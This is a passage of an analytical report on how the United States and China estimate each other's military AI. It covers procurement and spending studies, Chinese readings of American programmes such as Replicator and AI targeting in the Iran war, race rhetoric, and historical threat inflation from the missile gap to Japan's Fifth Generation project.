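Fedasiuk told The Washington Post in July 2026 that if Chinese models keep improving, the race "will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it". Deployment is the part of Chinese military AI that outsiders see least.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese armed forces came out in December 2025. According to Noury (2025), *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, the report found that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads at the end of 2024 and was building them more slowly than in earlier years, but was still on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China would also add six aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine. Noury gives no comparable number for AI.

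Anyone can check the forecasts of warheads and carriers, at least roughly, once the forecast dates arrive. But even these forecasts can be used in misleading comparisons. Noury describes a Chinese fleet of nine carriers as "just behind America's 11", which compares the number China may have in 2035 with the number the United States has now.

This mistake is even easier to make with AI. Earlier editions of the Pentagon report described the PLA's ambition to fight "intelligentized" wars, in which AI would support everything from surveillance to command. The phrase comes from Chinese doctrine, so it is good evidence of what Chinese commanders want but very weak evidence of what their units have. American officials know how badly some of their own AI programmes are going because auditors tell them, and they could easily compare those disappointments with a Chinese plan that has not yet been tried.

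In August 2026, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti presented a warning by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as a forecast. Michael was speaking at an AI event held in Washington by the news site Breitbart. According to RIA Novosti's headline, the Pentagon had declared that China could overtake the United States in the AI race. In the words the agency quotes, Michael said that if the United States did not lead in this field, its military and economic superiority would be at risk. He was describing the consequences of losing the lead, and the quoted remark contains no estimate of how likely that is or of what the PLA has.

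CNAS was more careful in its 2026 report, *Red Lines*. It found that leading Chinese models solved about 50% to 56% of the problems on a demanding software engineering test, within five to ten percentage points of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It judged them good enough to support intelligence analysis and help plan operations, but found that the Chinese military had not deployed them widely, because they use a lot of energy and respond slowly.

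The table asks of each claim what it compares.

| Claim | American side | Chinese side | Same kind of thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will have nine carriers, just behind America's 11 (Noury) | Ships in service now | Ships expected by 2035 | No |
| American superiority is at risk if the United States does not lead (Michael) | A future condition | No figure | Nothing to compare |
| Chinese models are three to 12 months behind (CNAS) | Released models | Released models | Yes, but only for models |
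| The PLA is seeking AI for cyberattack, surveillance and command (procurement notices) | Usually systems in service | Requests to suppliers | No |

### Contracts, spending and complaints

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, has warned that the United States could make the same error about Chinese AI that it made with the bomber gap or the missile gap. He has experience trying to get military units to use AI, as the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and before that as head of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. His warning is still an argument from analogy and needs evidence about China to support it.

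Most of that evidence comes from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that also studied the PLA's suppliers and its AI requests. Its older studies are dated, but they show how far public belief could differ from the record. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold tested the common claim that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. They estimated from published budgets and grants that it had spent a few billion in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that figure, but were more confident that the larger ones were wrong.

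In 2021 Fedasiuk, then at CSET, and two colleagues went through more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, broadly comparable with American military spending on AI at the time. The programme was real but much smaller than talk of Chinese dominance implied. The study covered only public contracts, so secret purchases would raise the total.

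A third CSET study, by Sam Bresnick in 2024, examined dozens of articles in which Chinese defence experts discussed AI in war. The experts worried about collecting and managing military data, whether networks and sensors were adequate, and how to test systems well enough to trust them. American officers would recognise these concerns. The experts had less reason than a government spokesman to flatter the PLA, although researchers who want funding have some reason to describe shortages.

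Estimates of government spending on AI have since become less reassuring for Americans. In 2025 the security firm Recorded Future judged that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded spending by American federal and state governments, but that private investment in American AI companies was far larger than in Chinese ones. The government figures alone make China look ahead, but an analyst who quotes only private investment may overlook that the Chinese government can direct its money to military needs.

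The CSET studies therefore support Shanahan's account of the past, since people did exaggerate Chinese spending and underrate the difficulties. But they are a weak guide to the present because all three draw on material from before DeepSeek's R1, and most of the experts Bresnick studied were writing before capable language models were freely available in China.

### Progress that Americans may be missing

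Americans have underestimated their rivals as well as overestimated them. They overestimated the Soviet arsenal during the missile gap, but for most of the following decade American agencies forecast too few Soviet missiles. Americans also underrated Chinese AI laboratories before January 2025, even though the evidence was public.

The same could happen with the PLA. The Anhui unit advertised for DeepSeek for its cyber range only about two months after R1 came out. A military that can adopt civilian models this quickly does not need to repeat the years of research behind them, so the obstacles that Chinese experts described earlier may shrink faster than they expected. Some may not shrink at all, since a language model cannot strengthen a weak radar or restore a jammed radio link.

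American estimates of Chinese AI are most likely to be too low for cyber operations. These need no new aircraft or ships, the models come ready to use, and outsiders see little until an attack succeeds. In July 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the government's test of writing attack code, against 57% for Mythos Preview. By September, according to the American developer that tested it, Zhipu's next model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, so an official relying on the July result would have been out of date within weeks.

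The gap in months between the two countries' models also matters less as the models improve. Chhabra argued that even a constant lead of six to nine months becomes worrying once the trailing model can do something dangerous. The United States could therefore stay ahead on every index while China gained the ability to cause serious damage, and analysts who estimated only the gap would have no warning.

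### What nobody can score yet

Nobody outside China knows how many PLA units routinely use AI, for what tasks, or how often it fails. Procurement notices don't contain this information, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no battlefield results either. Americans know more about their own military, but there is no public measure of how much AI improves the work of American units that use it, so a comparison would lack figures for both militaries.

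Analysts could narrow the uncertainty by making forecasts that later evidence can check. For example, they could forecast that the PLA will have a specific kind of system working in a given number of brigades by 2028, and record how confident they are and what would count as a miss. A claim that China "seeks to dominate" military AI is too vague to be proven wrong. Even a checkable forecast may take years to settle. The missile gap took almost four years to resolve, and missile launchers, which satellites can photograph, are easier to observe than AI.

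## How does Beijing read American AI?

Chinese officers and scholars follow American military AI closely, usually describe American plans correctly, and mostly think the United States is ahead. Their predictions of what those plans will achieve are less reliable. These findings come from their published writing. China keeps its official assessments of American AI secret, and its generals may privately believe something else.

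### What outsiders can read

Without official estimates to read, foreigners rely on several kinds of public source, each with its own readers.

| Chinese source | Main readers | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper | Soldiers and armed police | Its commentaries also urge the PLA to modernise |
| *China National Defense News* | Defence officials and the public | It aims partly to educate the public |
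| Military and technical journals | Officers, engineers and academics | Most people who write about military AI are enthusiasts |
| Ministry spokespeople | Journalists and foreign governments | They would criticise Washington whatever their private estimate |
| University research centres | Scholars, including foreign ones | The authors may not have seen any secret evidence |

Even the section in which a newspaper runs an article can matter. Air University's *PLA Media's First Reporting on Rapid Dragon* discusses a Chinese report on an American programme to launch cruise missiles from cargo aircraft. *China National Defense News* ran the report in its science section, although it usually editorialises about foreign militaries in its international section. The American analysts thought the report's calm tone probably meant that the PLA did not consider the programme much of a threat.

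*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with the words "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Almost all the writers wanted China to move quickly, though Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". People who think AI matters little to armies seldom write such articles, so the sample probably underrepresents them. The researchers say the articles offer insight into the Chinese military's official position but do not represent it.

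Foreigners also neglect some of what they could read. In January 2025 *PLA Daily* gave a full page to an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change war. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), a translation of the article, found that no Western policy outlet had translated or analysed the original at length. A specialist blog published a partial translation a year later, with errors.

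### The Third Offset Strategy

In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve American military superiority through new technologies, including AI. Chinese military writers had shown little interest in AI until then, and very few of the 140 articles appeared before 2015. The earliest, from 1988, described American software for helping commanders make decisions and advised China to "have some sense of urgency".

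Interest then rose quickly, and the strategy was only one of the reasons. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the *PLA Daily* article, argued that China could catch up gradually in older kinds of military technology but perhaps not in AI, "because war may not give you time to catch up". The White House also published two reports on AI that year, and in 2017 China issued a national AI plan with similar aims and recommendations. These events came too close together to separate their effects. But *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (Kania, 2017) found that close study of American plans, including the Third Offset, influenced the PLA's first ideas about AI in war. In a later Hoover Institution paper, Elsa Kania concluded that China's reaction to the strategy shaped the PLA's priorities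 for innovation.

According to Fan's *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some Chinese analysts called the strategy a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race. Others thought it was a hoax to cover American weaknesses, and a third group took it as a genuine effort to compete through technology. The first two groups distrusted what the United States had published, as some Soviet officials had distrusted the US decision to give up biological weapons.

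The engineers and officers who wrote about AI generally took the strategy seriously. Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the United States had "laid out a series of research plans in advance" to widen its lead. Wang correctly called them plans, but assumed they would work when warning that China faced a "huge generation gap" unless it acted urgently.

Some of the Pentagon's Third Offset plans did not materialise, at least under that name, and it stopped talking about a Third Offset within a few years. China's response lasted longer. Takagi (2025) writes in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* that the PLA's plan to fight "intelligentised" wars has become the focus of its military reforms. The announcement alone seems to have affected Chinese priorities, whatever the Pentagon later built.

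### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said it would help overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and people. Analysts who spoke to Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* were not alarmed. Some said China had been doing something similar for a decade (Lau, *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade*), and others thought the Pentagon might struggle to carry out the programme (South China Morning Post, *US plans to build up force of combat drones*).

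Chinese officials reacted more angrily to Hellscape, a related American idea to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones during an invasion. A defence ministry spokesman said its supporters should "prepare themselves to burn in hell", and a leading military outlet called the United States a "paper tiger".

Chinese specialists nevertheless proposed countering the drones with laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines, according to *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a paper for the US Naval War College. Easton concludes that the Chinese authorities find the American ideas "disquieting" but are probably not convinced that the programmes have succeeded.

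That was a reasonable view. Asia Times, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Replicator missed its August 2025 target after delays, rising costs and software problems, and that the Pentagon moved the work to a new organisation. A Chinese analyst could learn this from an American newspaper. Preparing countermeasures against a late programme is consistent with that view, since the drones may still arrive and a navy needs years to install lasers.

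The public insults are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese analysts believed. A reader who saw only the "paper tiger" remark would think Beijing had dismissed the programme, while the proposed countermeasures alone might suggest that it believed the drones were ready.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 12 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an AI acceleration strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, is meant to help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles.

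Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) is a long Chinese reading of the strategy and related American decisions. It draws on press releases, hearings and news reports, and generally keeps plans separate from results. For example, it describes the projects' aims without saying that they have been met, and presents a proposed rise in one office's budget, from $225 million to $55 billion, as a request to Congress. It also reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used the department's AI platform in five months. That figure comes from the Pentagon and measures how many people tried the software, not whether it made them better at their jobs.

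Tsinghua University's security centre also reads American sources quickly. On 24 April 2026 West Point's Modern War Institute published an article by US Army officers about an experiment with AI in a brigade headquarters. Within a week, a Tsinghua digest had summarised it in Chinese, reporting that AI had helped the staff produce a brigade's orders in about 23 hours, faster than an ordinary staff could. The digest also included the officers' warnings that the software could make factual errors and might fail in a contested environment, which suggests it was not meant only to alarm Chinese generals.

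Chinese readers may still miss how much of the January strategy is an admission of weakness. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) says the strategy targets the bureaucratic friction that keeps the Pentagon from using technology it already has. The Fudan authors note Hegseth's promise to remove bureaucratic barriers but stress the American determination to move fast. Both readings fit the text, since a government may order its armed forces to speed up because it is confident or because it worries that they are slow.

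The Fudan paper also criticizes the United States for being too secretive. Commercial AI models now run on classified military networks, where reporters, outside researchers and even some members of Congress can't see the details. Foreigners can read the contracts' general terms but seldom learn how officers use the models. Chinese analysts studying this part of American AI face some of the same difficulties as American analysts studying the PLA.

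### AI targeting in the Iran war

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gave Chinese analysts real combat to study. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said American forces had used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets, in a 38-day campaign against 13,000 targets.

That is about 340 targets a day, but AI did not necessarily find them all. Maven may have suggested some targets, sorted information about others and added little to the rest. Stanley said AI had helped forces make better and faster decisions, but outsiders cannot compare the campaign with the same one fought without AI.

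*PLA Daily* was less cautious. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported that an April commentary in the newspaper said the war had "practically demonstrated and validated" the military potential of AI. The commentary called this the first time AI had been used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results of strikes, and said that the PLA had to adopt the technology quickly. *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, from the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻, similarly claimed that large AI models had been used in a command centre for the first time.

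The *PLA Daily* commentary comes close to treating a military's account of its own success as proof. The United States had undoubtedly used the system, so the capability was fielded, not merely announced. But the Pentagon had strong reasons to praise it, and *PLA Daily* had its own reason to agree, because the example supported its call for faster change. The newspaper has long been able to cite American wars as examples. *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) traces the PLA's reforms partly to the precision weapons that the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War.

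Other Chinese writers drew different lessons from the same war. The Fudan authors discussed the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 100 people, and declined to blame AI because the public evidence was insufficient, although an accusation would have suited Beijing's criticism of American military AI. They were writing in English and may have chosen a tone that foreign scholars would respect. China Military's *Behind gunfire and bloodshed, how is the Middle East situation being turned* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, concentrated on AI-made videos that the White House had posted about the war and described them as an effort to show off American dominance.

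*Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues that the PLA's long investment in AI-controlled drone swarms and large reconnaissance drones is probably skewing its conclusions about Ukraine and the Middle East. Having invested in swarms, the PLA has reason to notice evidence that they work. If the paper is right, Chinese estimates may be wrong even where the American evidence is plentiful.

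### Does Beijing take race talk as policy?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. A Chinese official who took this for government policy would have been wrong at the time. Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that such ideas had so far had little influence on American military and industrial policy.

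Race talk has since become harder to distinguish from American aims. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and the Pentagon's public description of its planned supercomputers opens with a promise to win an arms race. A Chinese official who now takes this language as a statement of American aims is reading it correctly. But the government's actions do not always match its language. It has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country set on denying its rival every advantage would be unlikely to do.

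Chinese spokespeople tend to choose the more threatening interpretation of American AI. In March 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about press reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to scan China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. Spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). The reporter had also quoted an unnamed person who described the American plan as a response to what was "coming out of China", so each side was presenting its own conduct as a reaction to the other's.

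Eight days later the defence ministry responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all such weapons had to stay under human control. In his full answer, Jiang warned that unrestricted military AI could make the disasters of the film *The Terminator* come true, and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military hegemony". The Fudan authors reported more precisely that the Pentagon wanted companies to allow any lawful use, which is broad but not unrestricted.

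American strategy documents can be read as either hostile or friendly. Seawaves' *Chinese Propaganda on US 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) records a question that a reporter asked Jiang in January 2026 about the new National Defense Strategy. The reporter described American promises of more contact between the two militaries and of deterrence without confrontation, along with a plan for strong defences on the chain of islands off China's coast. Jiang answered that the right approach was mutual respect and peaceful coexistence.

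Software may not make public American documents easier for Beijing to interpret. Probasco and colleagues argue that American officials should rethink how they signal their intentions because the PLA is interested in AI that processes public information. A system that counts how often Americans mention an AI race, without distinguishing policymakers from other speakers, could make it even harder to tell American policy from the many other views expressed in an open society.

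Americans can make the same mistake about Chinese speakers. In September 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not set government policy. He also spoke of stopping another country from dominating, which China might try to do by giving away good models.

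### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Some Americans believe that the first country to build it could gain lasting military dominance, and that China is already racing to be first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little evidence that China is racing. It finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it wants to build superintelligence first.

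This agrees with Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, and with an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, which argues that Chinese companies usually prefer models that are "good enough", cheap and widely used.

The evidence is mixed. The 2025 *PLA Daily* article shows that military theorists were thinking about how AGI would change war, but not that China had a programme to build it. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. Chinese developers may also be holding back because American export rules limit their supply of advanced chips, in which case China's behaviour is weaker evidence of what its leaders want.

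A secret programme would be hard to rule out completely. Katzke and Futerman think a state probably couldn't hide one because of its scale, so the absence of any sign should be some evidence that none exists. But the data centres it would need can also train commercial models, so foreigners would probably notice an enormous new computing project before they learned its purpose.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the claim that it is already racing becomes widely accepted. Katzke and Futerman explain why this could happen even to a government that would rather not race. In what they call a trust dilemma, each state prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

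The following invented values show how that works. Suppose Beijing values the outcome at 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if only China races, 1 if both race and 0 if only the United States races. Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. Then:

Holding back is worth 4*p*

Racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Holding back is better for Beijing only if *p* is above 50%. If American talk of an AI race lowered *p* from 70% to 40%, Beijing would switch to racing even though its technology and preferences had not changed.

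The argument depends on how much Beijing fears an American superintelligence. If China assigned a value of 2 instead of 0 to the outcome in which only the United States races, holding back would be worth 2*p* + 2, and China would do better by holding back, whatever it expected Washington to do. Chinese leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible, or that it would be decisive, can therefore ignore much American talk of a race. The danger is greater if Americans persuade them that the technology would be decisive and that the United States is determined to get it first.

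### The "China threat" and Chinese secrecy

Chinese officials regularly say that the United States exaggerates a "China threat" to justify its own military build-up. They make this objection to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces. They also say that the United States is the country that seeks dominance, uses AI in wars abroad and threatens Chinese networks, and that China wants the United Nations to lead on rules for AI.

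Some of the evidence supports them, including CSET's finding that Americans had exaggerated Chinese government spending on AI. Rendall and colleagues also think some Americans may be inflating the threat deliberately.

Critics reply that China makes exaggeration easy by publishing so little. Experts cited in Euronews' *AI is the key to global power status* (2026) said the true extent of China's military AI was unclear, despite its displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs. China could answer some of the claims by publishing a military AI budget or inviting observers to an exercise, but it has done neither.

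Official denials do little to settle the argument, because China would issue them whether its military AI was weak or strong. CSET researchers made a similar point about China's official plans, which sceptics can dismiss as "cheap talk", and studied journals written by officers and engineers instead. But Chinese secrecy does not make any particular American estimate correct.

### Too high, too low or uncertain?

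Chinese military writers have consistently put the United States ahead in AI. In the Lancaster study, they mentioned it more often than all other countries combined and wrote about narrowing the gap, not about having overtaken it. Some thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, describes matching or exceeding American forces by mid-century as the PLA's most ambitious goal.

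These writers were probably right that the United States led, at least in civilian AI and in wartime experience with the technology. They may have exaggerated its lead, though CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that the two militaries are hard to compare. Most of the journal evidence predates China's recent gains in open models, so an officer writing today might be more confident about China's position.

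Chinese observers' errors depend on the kind of American information they can get. They judged Replicator fairly well because American reporters covered its failures as well as its launch. They seem most likely to have overrated AI targeting in Iran, because the Pentagon published the number of targets and kept most of the evidence about mistakes on classified networks. If the PLA also overrates AI as a technology, a possibility Takagi raises, it will tend to overrate any American programme that uses it.

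Chinese spokespeople tend to favor the more hostile interpretation of American intentions, but nobody outside the leadership knows whether the leaders believe it or it is diplomacy. Published Chinese estimates tend to overestimate somewhat what American military AI can achieve, and are mostly accurate about what Washington has announced. China's leaders may hold different estimates, based on stolen documents or on intelligence reports written to please them.

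## Is openness the cause, or do domestic interests do the work?

Many scholars trace threat inflation to domestic interests in the alarmed country. In their view, people who benefit from fear of a rival exaggerate the threat, and the rival's secrecy matters only because it keeps anyone from proving them wrong.

An invented example shows why such people have an advantage. Suppose a new weapon costs $13 billion, or $100 for each of 130 million households. Hardly anyone will spend a weekend studying Soviet factories to save $100. A contractor that keeps 8% of the money earns about $1 billion and can afford a large staff to argue that the threat is real. The air force gets its squadrons, a senator gets a campaign issue and jobs at home, and a newspaper gets a story. None of them has to lie; an officer who has spent a career preparing to fight bombers, for example, will sincerely notice evidence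 of bombers.

The people who gain from competitive policies often control the information about foreign threats too. Rendall and colleagues liken lobbying by AI companies to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in such policies exaggerated those threats. They cite the political scientist Jack Snyder, whose *Myths of Empire* (1991) describes how such groups support each other's claims about threats in exchange for support for their own, which leaves the country more alarmed than any of them needed. Snyder thought democracies were less prone to this than states run by a few powerful cartels, because open debate lets opponents attack the myths.

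Secrecy still matters. In December 1958 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The aircraft in its pictures was an ordinary jet that never went into production. But supporters of the American nuclear aircraft programme could use the report to argue for more money, and no outsider could inspect the Soviet plane.

### Same secrecy, different figures

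The missile gap allows a fairly clean test because every American agency faced the same Soviet secrecy, so secrecy cannot explain why their estimates differed. In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The true number of launchers would be four. The highest estimate came from the service that would get the money for missiles and bombers.

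The Army and Navy's error of 46 missiles is harder to explain with the interest-group account. Both services stood to gain from a small Soviet force, but they forecast more than ten times the real number of missiles. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet its forecast for 1963 was over four times the real number. Something besides budgets raised all the forecasts in those years, probably the shared belief that the Soviet Union meant to deploy its first missile in large numbers.

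An agency's interests were also a better guide to how its forecast ranked against the others than to how accurate it was. In 1964 the Air Force again gave the highest range, but this time even that range was far too low. An official who had learned from 1960 to discount Air Force estimates would have been further off by doing so in 1964.

The disagreement narrowed once satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites, though the Air Force still objected to the lower figure. Domestic interests had influenced the estimates where secrecy left uncertainty, and the photographs removed much of that uncertainty.

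### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

If secrecy were necessary for the error, an open rival should not cause it. Japan in the early 1980s was an American ally and a democracy with a free press, and it announced its most ambitious computer project to a large foreign audience.

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had been defined by their hardware, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The new machines were meant to reason from large stores of knowledge, understand speech and ordinary language, and translate between languages. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many Americans credited with Japan's success in cars and electronics, opened a research institute for the project in April 1982, with about 40 researchers drawn mostly from the big computer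 companies. The project was planned to last ten years.

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate the knowledge industry as it was coming to dominate consumer electronics, and that the United States might have to fall back on farming. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the kind of AI Japan had chosen and had co-founded companies that sold it.

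Governments responded quickly. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which planned a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run a naval battle. Some DARPA officials already wanted a large computing programme, and the Japanese project helped them win Congress's support. American computer and chip companies set up a research consortium under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. Britain, which had sent a delegation to Japan, started the Alvey programme in 1983. British AI researchers welcomed it, having lost much of their funding after a damning official review ten years earlier.

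| Programme | Approximate cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | $400 million | Working parallel computers, no commercial success |
| US Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $1 billion | Advances in chips and parallel computing, no thinking machine |
| Britain's Alvey programme, from 1983 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Closer links between universities and industry, few products |

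Early Western accounts put the Japanese budget at about $850 million, including expected contributions from companies. Japan spent roughly half that. At 1983 exchange rates, the American and British programmes together cost about $1.5 billion, nearly four times as much as the Japanese project that had helped prompt them.

The Japanese researchers built the computers they had designed, which could run hundreds of processors at once on problems in formal logic. But ordinary commercial machines were improving so fast that specialised ones had little advantage, and nobody knew how to write down enough knowledge to make a computer converse or translate well. In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the government was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japanese companies had shown little interest.

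The error therefore did not require secrecy. The foreigners who overrated the project had its published plan and could visit the institute and read its papers, but they mistook the project's goals for a forecast. Americans later made the same mistake with Chinese military plans, as did Chinese engineers with the American Third Offset Strategy.

The case is a limited test. Few American officials could read Japanese, so Japan was less open to them in practice than in principle. They misjudged the outcome of research, which the Japanese themselves could not predict, whereas the Soviet government knew exactly how many missiles it had. Japan's reputation also made the alarm more reasonable than it looks now, because Japanese firms were then taking over the world market for memory chips. American chipmakers who warned about that were right, although they had an interest in saying so.

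Domestic interests also seem to have shaped Soviet estimates of American tanks. Although the United States was the open rival, Soviet officers whose careers depended on tank production accepted a figure far higher than American factories had ever built.

### Selling the race in Washington

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code on the page linked to a letter from Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, with a five-point plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with this advertisement and describes how American companies have used the story of a race with China.

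The story took hold after China published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed at world leadership by 2030. In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the military, made a different case, telling a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The CSET study of purchasing records had estimated that the two countries' militaries spent about the same amount on AI in 2020. The two claims may measure different things, but members of Congress had no Chinese budget to check either against. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Transformer reports that Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period.

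The clearest case of a claim that depended on Chinese secrecy also dates from 2017. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could keep up. One official eventually concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The claim would have been much harder to make about a programme in a more open country, such as France.

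Companies also use China to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on the most powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Lawfare noted that when industry wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

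The argument that America must beat China does not always decide policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that it regulated models by their size rather than by the risk of how people used them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although few senators of either party disputed that there was a race. At a hearing that May, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same.

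More money has followed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, their executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The money was meant to help elect friendly politicians, and much of it may have had nothing to do with China.

### Interests that pull the other way

If interests explained everything, it would help to know which interests. Companies in the same industry want Washington to believe quite different things.

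| Who | What they have argued | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Palantir | The country that puts AI into its military fastest wins | Defence contracts |
| OpenAI | Beating China requires faster building and lighter rules | Data centres, copyright exemptions, government customers |
| Anthropic | China must not build powerful AI first | Export controls that slow its Chinese competitors |
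| Nvidia | Export controls are misguided, and America wins by sharing its technology | Chip sales in China |

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has good reason to play down the danger. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, and Nvidia was among the companies that objected in August 2026. The trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter export controls. The White House has used the same race to justify selling chips to China, arguing that the winner will be the country whose technology the world runs on.

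On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes the delay to lobbying by technology executives. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) found the reason unclear, and some of its sources said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. Both reported Trump's own explanation that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

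In the 1950s, supporters of more bombers and missiles said the United States was falling behind, whereas Trump said it was ahead in AI, and the tests of released models support that claim. People can therefore believe in a race even if China's models are not secret and nobody exaggerates them. Their estimate of China's strength can be roughly correct, while the doubtful assumptions are all about what China wants and how much coming second would hurt the United States.

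By September the companies had shifted. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown and for negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Trump rejected it, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the risks as overblown, and David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected an attempt to use regulation to hold back newer competitors.

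A simple interest-group account would not have predicted that developers who had profited from the race would ask to slow it, or that the president would keep insisting on it without their support. One can rescue the account by saying, as Sacks did, that the developers feared lawsuits, or that they wanted rules only big firms could meet. But an explanation that fits both the alarm and the request to slow down does not explain much. Testing it requires specifying beforehand who gains from which estimate and whose view will prevail.

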